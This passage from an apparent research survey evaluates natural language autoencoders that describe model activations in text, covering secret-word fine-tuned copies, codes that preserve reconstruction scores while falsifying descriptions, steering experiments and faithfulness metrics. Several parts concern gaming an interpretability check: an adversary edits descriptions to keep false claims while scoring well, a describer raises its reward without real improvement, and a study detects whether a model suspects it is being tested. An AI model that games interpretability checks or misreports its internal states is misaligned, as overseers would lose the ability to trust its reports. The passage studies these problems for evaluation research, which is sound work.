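The example also doesn't show that the describer bypassed the vectors, even though its descriptions match the texts (0.80) better than they match the vectors (0.60). The vectors are an NLA's only source of information about the passage. The vectors might encode the topic in a few directions and vary more along others, such as position in the sentence. Cosine distance would then mostly reflect position, while the descriptions and the texts would both reflect the topic.

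### Vectors from other models and other prompts

The researcher can also compare the same descriptions with vectors from an untrained model of the same design. An untrained model, with its random weights, still produces similar vectors for passages that share many words. If the descriptions correlate at 0.60 with the trained model's vectors and at 0.55 with the untrained model's, word overlap could explain most of the match.

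Comparing against vectors from a different trained model is a much stricter test. Two good models may represent the same texts similarly, in which case a describer that correctly reports what one encodes will also match the other. Equal scores therefore undermine only the claim that the descriptions are specific to one model. Studies should also report the correlation between the two models' distances, because if it is close to 1, no set of descriptions could fit one model much better than the other.

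Changing the activation while keeping everything else the same tests whether a method uses the activation. This matters for methods that also read the prompt, such as Concept Lens, which Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) introduced in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. The model under study reads the prompt and proposes phrases such as "black hole", which the method then ranks by how well they match the activation. Any phrase proposed this way will probably suit the prompt, so a plausible result is weak evidence that the method used the activation. Gong and colleagues therefore kept the candidates fixed and replaced the activation with one from a paired prompt that required a different concept. The ranking shifted towards the other prompt's concept.

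This result shows that the ranking depends on the activation. But the new activation came from a different text, so the ranking could still reflect only what each text said. Ruling that out requires running the same text through a different model.

### One text in three copies of a model

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. For each of four language models with publicly released NLAs, they took three copies, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They described the copies' activations with the original model's NLA, which wasn't trained on the copies and so couldn't have learned the words from them.

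All the copies received the same four prompts, none of which contained a secret word. The comparison covers only the prompts and the fixed formatting around them, not the replies, where the copies' hints could have given the words away. These are the shares of token positions at which the descriptions named a secret word:

| Original model | The copy's own word | Another copy's word |
|---|---|---|
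| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

At one token of a prompt asking for the secret word, the description for the "moon" copy of Gemma-3-12B mentioned moon trivia, the one for the "ship" copy mentioned word associations for "ship", and the one for the "snow" copy mentioned snow, ice and weather. All three descriptions also described the text as a quiz or word puzzle, so they shared much of their content.

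Text inversion can't explain the different words, because the text was identical. Random sampling can't explain them either, since the NLA always chose the most probable token and the descriptions named the copy's own word far more often than the others. This is good evidence that NLA descriptions can reflect something in the model beyond its input. But fine-tuning had trained each copy to rely on one particular word, which makes this a favourable case, and it doesn't show how much descriptions of an ordinary model reveal beyond the input text.

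The test also provides little evidence about similarity structure, because Torrielli and colleagues counted words and did not compare distances. Three copies give only three distances for each text, and with six possible assignments of descriptions to copies, a Mantel test could not give a p-value below 1/6. Even if every description named the right word, the distances might not match. The activations of the "moon" copy could lie closer to those of the "snow" copy than to those of the "ship" copy, while the descriptions suggested the reverse. At most positions, the descriptions didn't name the word, and they may have been nearly the same for all three copies.

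A structure test would need more copies. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, four for each of five secret words, which would give 190 pairwise distances for a single text. The researcher would subtract the copies' average activation at the chosen token from each copy's activation there, compute the distances between copies, and correlate them with the distances between the descriptions. Every copy reads the same text, so the text distances are all zero and the correlation doesn't need to control for them. The four copies with the same word also provide a check, because their descriptions should be closer to one another than to those of copies with other words. The researcher could also compute the correlation within each group of four, to avoid judging the describer on its ability to name the five words.

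The describer for this test should come from the original model. Bersia and Gaintseva compared activation oracles trained on the original Qwen3-8B with oracles trained on the fine-tuned copies. For copies that gave helpful hints and had received only secret-word training, the original model's oracle named the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. Linear probes could still find the word inside the last group of oracles, so these oracles had the information but often failed to report it. Perhaps an oracle learns to leave out a word that is present in every training example because it doesn't help tell the examples apart. In a structure test, such an oracle could give similar descriptions to copies whose activations differ. Matching descriptions of the same text are therefore weak evidence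 that two models represent it in the same way.

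## Checking whether the descriptions are true

A description can keep its distances from other descriptions, and allow the right vector to be reconstructed, even if every claim in it is false. Structure correlation and reconstruction scores therefore can't show that descriptions are true. Controls for the input text can't either, though they can show that the descriptions depend on the model's vectors.

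### A code that reconstruction cannot detect

Denamganaï proves this for reconstruction with an argument about codes. A code here is any reversible rule that turns each text into another text, such as exchanging "cooking" and "tax law" wherever either appears. The argument has four steps:

1. An NLA's verbalizer writes a description z of an activation, and its reconstructor turns z into a vector, AR(z).
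2. A researcher applies a code σ to everything the verbalizer writes, so readers now receive σ(z). A passage about cooking gets a description about tax law.
3. The researcher also changes the reconstructor so that it reverses the code before doing anything else.
4. The rebuilt vector is AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))), which is simply AR(z).

Every activation gets the same rebuilt vector as before, so the cosine, the FVE and any other score that depends only on the rebuilt vectors stay the same.

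The code does change what a reader learns. If it swaps a true claim with a rival account's false claim, a reader who takes the words literally will prefer the rival account. If a researcher picks the code at random from all possible codes, the reader does no better than with a description of something else. A high reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that a reader learns anything true.

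The proof compares different codings of one NLA. Denamganaï points out that reconstruction and usefulness to a reader might still go together among the NLAs that training produces. The warm start on readable summaries and the penalty for drifting from their style both favour ordinary English. But neither is part of the reconstruction score, and milder codes do arise. Dingeto's small NLAs, for example, came to depend on false wording in all five standard training runs. In one case, the wording described a detail from later in the text than the activation, so the activation could not have contained it. The NLA apparently used that part of the sentence to transmit something else.

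### Codes that keep the distances between texts

Denamganaï's proof doesn't cover structure correlation, but a parallel result follows from the definitions. Let e(z) be the text encoder's vector for description z, and d the distance between two such vectors. Suppose a code leaves all the distances between descriptions as they were:

d(e(σ(zᵢ)), e(σ(zⱼ))) = d(e(zᵢ), e(zⱼ)) for every pair i, j

The table of description distances then stays the same, and so does everything computed from it and the table of vector distances, including the structure correlation, the p-value of the Mantel test and the nearest-neighbour overlap.

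Far fewer codes meet this condition than meet the one in Denamganaï's proof, because the text encoder doesn't adapt to the code. With cosine distance and encoded texts of length one, a code meets this condition only if its effect on the whole set is a rotation or a reflection. Rank correlation is less strict, since it only requires the distances to stay in the same order.

An invented example shows how little the score depends on whether the descriptions are true. Four passages are a formal contract, a chatty contract, a formal recipe and a chatty recipe, and the original descriptions identify them correctly. Two descriptions are 0.2 apart if they differ only in tone, 0.6 if they differ only in subject and 0.8 if they differ in both. The distances between the passages' activations are exactly the same.

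| Code applied to the descriptions | Descriptions still true | Structure correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Exchange "formal" and "chatty" | 0 of 4 | 1 |
| Exchange "formal" and "chatty", and "contract" and "recipe" | 0 of 4 | 1 |
| Exchange "chatty contract" and "formal recipe" | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |

Only one code leaves any description true, and it gets the lowest score. A real encoder wouldn't space the texts so regularly, so swapping "formal" and "chatty" would probably change the score a little, but might not lower it.

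An encoder with fixed meanings would detect a code that breaks up the relations between texts. Replacing each description with an unrelated text would reduce the correlation to about zero. Replacing each word with the same random word each time would lower it less, because descriptions that shared words would still share the replacements. However, the replacements for synonyms such as "film" and "movie" would no longer be related in meaning.

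Fixed meanings are more useful if the researcher also encodes each passage and compares it with its own description. The formal contract should then lie closer to "formal contract" than to "chatty recipe", so this comparison can expose the codes that the structure correlation misses. The comparison only works for claims about the input text.

Using an NLA's reconstructor as the text encoder removes even the partial protection. A reconstructor that has adapted to the code maps σ(z) to the same vector that the original reconstructor produced for z, so the structure correlation is the same under every code, including a random one. An evaluation should therefore also compute the distances between descriptions with an encoder that was never trained with the describer.

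### NLAs started from false statements

If the reconstruction score doesn't make descriptions true, the texts used for the warm start may matter a great deal. Denamganaï cites an experiment that tested this by training two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. Claude wrote the warm-start texts, which were the usual summaries of each passage for one NLA and false nonsense related to the passage for the other. Both NLAs then received the same reconstruction training.

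| | Started from usual summaries | Started from false statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

To measure plausibility, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new passages into claims and judged each claim against its passage. It judged 99.3% of the second NLA's claims implausible, yet that NLA rebuilt the activations almost as well as the first, ordinary NLA. Most of the ordinary NLA's claims were also wrong, and training it for reconstruction had made it less accurate.

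The false statements still contained useful information. Claude usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods. An NLA started from only the last paragraph of each normal summary, which concerns the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67, so those words may be enough for much of the reconstruction. The reconstructor may also have learned a code in which particular falsehoods correspond to particular passages. But Denamganaï notes that neither NLA is simply a relabelled version of the other.

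In another run, Claude ended every summary with a call to destroy Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 rounds of training. It was the same for every activation, so it took up limited space without helping the reconstructor. Training still kept false statements that carried information.

The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own training run. A claim counted as plausible only if it was true of the passage, so a correct claim about the model's processing could have counted as implausible. The researchers didn't compare distances between descriptions. But the two NLAs rebuild the activations about equally well, so the distances between their rebuilt vectors should follow the original distances about equally well.

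### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for false claims in NLA descriptions for a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims and check them against the input text. About 64% of claims about the theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named people, places or works and 24% of those about specific details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. Such errors hardly affect the distances between passages on different subjects, but they make close neighbours much harder to tell apart.

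The same researchers tested whether they could use the reconstructor to identify false claims. They deleted one claim at a time, rebuilt the activation from the rest, and measured how much the error grew. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. Deleting a false claim also increased the error more if the claim was related to the passage's topic. This makes sense, because the name of a Korean chronicle that the passage never mentions still points the reconstructor towards Korean history.

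The share of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued, while the quality of the writing declined. Šekrst and Geld conclude that reconstruction puts no real pressure on descriptions to be accurate. The flat rate supports this conclusion, since strong pressure should have reduced false claims, but something else in training could have offset a weak pressure.

The score is even less reliable when someone tries to exploit it. Dingeto had an adversary edit descriptions to raise the reconstruction score while keeping false claims in them. The edits removed about 87% of the penalty for the false claims.

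It is safer to check each claim against evidence that doesn't depend on the reconstructor. This can be the passage itself for claims about the input, or a linear probe for facts that an activation should contain. Dingeto continued training the small language model Pythia-160M with extra linear predictors, which kept chosen facts, such as whether certain words occur in the text, easy to read from its activations. A newly trained probe then ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a model without the extra predictors. On the adversary's descriptions, the figures were 95% and 51%. This method requires retraining the model under study and covers only facts chosen in advance.

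### Editing a description and steering the model

Reading a passage can't confirm a claim about what a model's internal state does. The usual test is to change that internal state and see whether the output changes as the claim implies. Šekrst and Geld use an earlier experiment as their standard. In that experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

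Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted this test to descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". NLA descriptions at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then took these steps:

1. They rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
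2. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original's vector from the edited one's to get a difference vector, Δ.
3. They added Δ to the activation h at the line break, scaled by a chosen strength α: h + α|h|Δ/|Δ|.
4. They let the model finish the couplet.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, no completion ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly half, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A strength of 0.5 is a large change, because the added vector is half as long as the activation. Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

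Because the edited description contained "mouse" and "house", the vector might simply have made those words more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions of one token and added the resulting vector at that token. The edit changed only how the descriptions characterised the reward, but the model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector.

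Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector contains whatever the researchers wrote into the description, so adding it may work like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalized. If so, the state affects the choice, but it could represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain answers instead of a belief. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

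In the steering formula, the direction of the added vector depends only on the two texts. A researcher could write both by hand and get the same direction even if the describer had never mentioned a rabbit. The test is therefore better evidence that the reconstructor turns words into directions the model uses than that the original description was true. A useful control would be to add the same vector at a token whose description doesn't mention rhyme. If "mouse" appeared just as often, the result would be weak evidence of a plan at the line break.

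Sometimes nobody can observe the fact a description reports, but a researcher can predict how it should vary. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They compared test transcripts with ordinary use, steered the model towards or away from such suspicion, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The descriptions' references to testing generally rose or fell as predicted.

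Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only how artificial the prompt looks would vary in the same way. It would help to test cases that separate the two explanations, such as ordinary requests from real users that look like benchmark questions.

### Tasks with known answers

A researcher can also set up cases where the answer is known in advance and check whether the descriptions reveal it. Bazzani and Mossing did this for Qwen3-8B and followed the scores over 500 rounds of training. As an earlier section noted, all of them improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, they diverged, while reconstruction kept improving:

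| Task for a reader of the descriptions | Source of the answer | Trend after round 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Date an old book to one of three periods | Date of composition | Declined |
| Name a method for a maths problem | A judge's view of what is plausible | Declined |
| Guess a blogger's age group | Data on the authors | No improvement |
| Decide whether a hint caused a wrong answer | A rerun without the hint | No improvement |
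| Name the secret word of a fine-tuned copy | The copy's training | Kept rising for most of training |
| Name a concept that researchers added to the activations | The added vector | Kept rising for most of training |

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a description can lack useful information for three reasons: the activation doesn't contain it, reporting it improves reconstruction too little, or the describer hasn't yet learned to report it. More training helps only with the third. Information missing from the activations can't explain the decline for book dates, because the activations come from a fixed model and earlier versions of the same NLAs described them better. That explanation remains plausible for the blogger's age and the effect of the hint.

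The tasks differ in how well they test whether a description is true. In the maths task, Qwen answers without writing out any steps, and a judge decides whether the description mentions a method that suits the problem. A describer that recognised the type of problem could pass by naming a standard method, even if Qwen hadn't used it.

In the stricter hint task, Qwen sees 30 questions with a square beside the correct option, then one with a square beside a wrong option. Bazzani and Mossing ran the last question five times with the hint and five times without it. They counted the hint as the cause of Qwen's answer only if Qwen chose the marked option in at least four of the five runs with the hint and answered correctly in at least four of the five without it. In an earlier version, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked only whether the squares marked correct answers, which anyone can determine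 from the questions.

Adding a known concept to an activation is an especially good way to test whether descriptions are true, because the researcher knows what changed and the input text doesn't reveal it. A describer that only reconstructs the text will fail. To test similarity structure as well, a researcher could separately add each of 50 concept vectors to the same activation, then compare the distances between the resulting activations with the distances between their descriptions. Checking whether each description names the added concept would separately test whether it is true.

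### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing ended training with a short phase of 50 rounds that rewarded accuracy. A judge read the passage and four possible continuations and scored each description from 1 to 9. The reward made the checkable claims much more accurate and increased vagueness only slightly.

Rewarding accuracy throughout training made the descriptions vaguer. For the notice about Korean courses, the ordinary NLA named the wrong universities, while the one rewarded for accuracy described only an academic event in a "likely university setting".

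Even the short phase made the descriptions less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. This may be because the judge compared claims with the text, which taught the describer to report what a reader of the text would expect. The judge couldn't check claims about the model's inner state, so those claims neither gained nor lost points, and the reward gave no direct incentive to make them more accurate. Readers may still trust them more once the surrounding claims are correct.

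*Faithful Activation Verbalization* rewarded accuracy differently. Its text-inversion model produced eight candidate texts for each activation. The researchers scored each text by how well another model could answer questions from it and whether it contained the right names and numbers, then trained the text-inversion model to favor the higher-scoring candidates.

For Llama-3.1-8B, four rounds of this training raised the average score on the questions from 0.458 to 0.608, compared with 0.492 for the best competing method. However, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28.4%, and from 0.3% to 55.5% for a larger Mistral model. Repetition could affect the distances between descriptions much as a template does, so researchers should measure the structure correlation again after such training.

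Rewards can also raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Dingeto tried rewarding a released NLA for writing clauses that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no improvement. The describer had mainly merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

### Testing the metric itself

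A metric meant to detect false descriptions needs testing too, on cases where the truth is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), by Zaman and Srivastava, does this for metrics that judge how a model explains its own answers. The method has three steps:

1. Edit a model so that it relies on a chosen fact, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.
2. Write two explanations of an answer that depends on that fact. One places the tower in Rome and is faithful to the edited model. The other places it in Paris and is unfaithful, although it is true of the real tower.
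3. Apply the metric to many such pairs and report its diagnosticity, which is the share of pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation higher. Guessing gives 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models. No metric was significantly better than guessing in every one of the eight task-model combinations. One metric replaces the explanation with meaningless filler and measures how much the model's answer changes. On fact-checking, its diagnosticity was 0.824 for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.280 for Gemma-2-9B. The most dependable metric, which rewords the explanation instead, had a diagnosticity between 0.509 and 0.609.

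Metrics that gave only a yes-or-no verdict did far worse. The filler metric scored 0.824 in its graded version but 0.008 in its yes-or-no version, probably because both explanations in a pair usually get the same verdict and a tie doesn't count as a success. Even if all the other pairs were ties and each counted as half a success, the score would be only 0.504.

The labels in such a test also need checking, because an edit may fail. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the faithful explanation was more likely than the unfaithful one under the edited model. This was nearly always true on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies. One metric reached 0.939 on analogies with Gemma, but that score is hard to interpret because the explanations labeled faithful may not have been.

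The same approach can show which errors a structure correlation detects. The researcher starts with items whose true descriptions are known, such as Dingeto's generated scenes, and makes several damaged copies of the whole set of descriptions. One copy might swap the descriptions of close neighbours, another might get the details wrong, and a third might rewrite every description in a consistent code. The researcher then repeats the comparison with new items each time. The diagnosticity for each kind of damage is the share of repetitions in which the true set scores higher than the damaged copy.

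Swapping "formal" and "chatty" in the four-passage example would produce a tie every time, and the earlier five-item example shows that swapping two neighbours can even raise the score. Also comparing each description with its own passage should detect both errors. The errors introduced for the test should resemble the mistakes that describers make. Zaman and Srivastava found that metrics generally scored lower on model-written explanations than on ones made for the test, so a metric that detects only crude errors may miss a description with the right theme and the wrong details.
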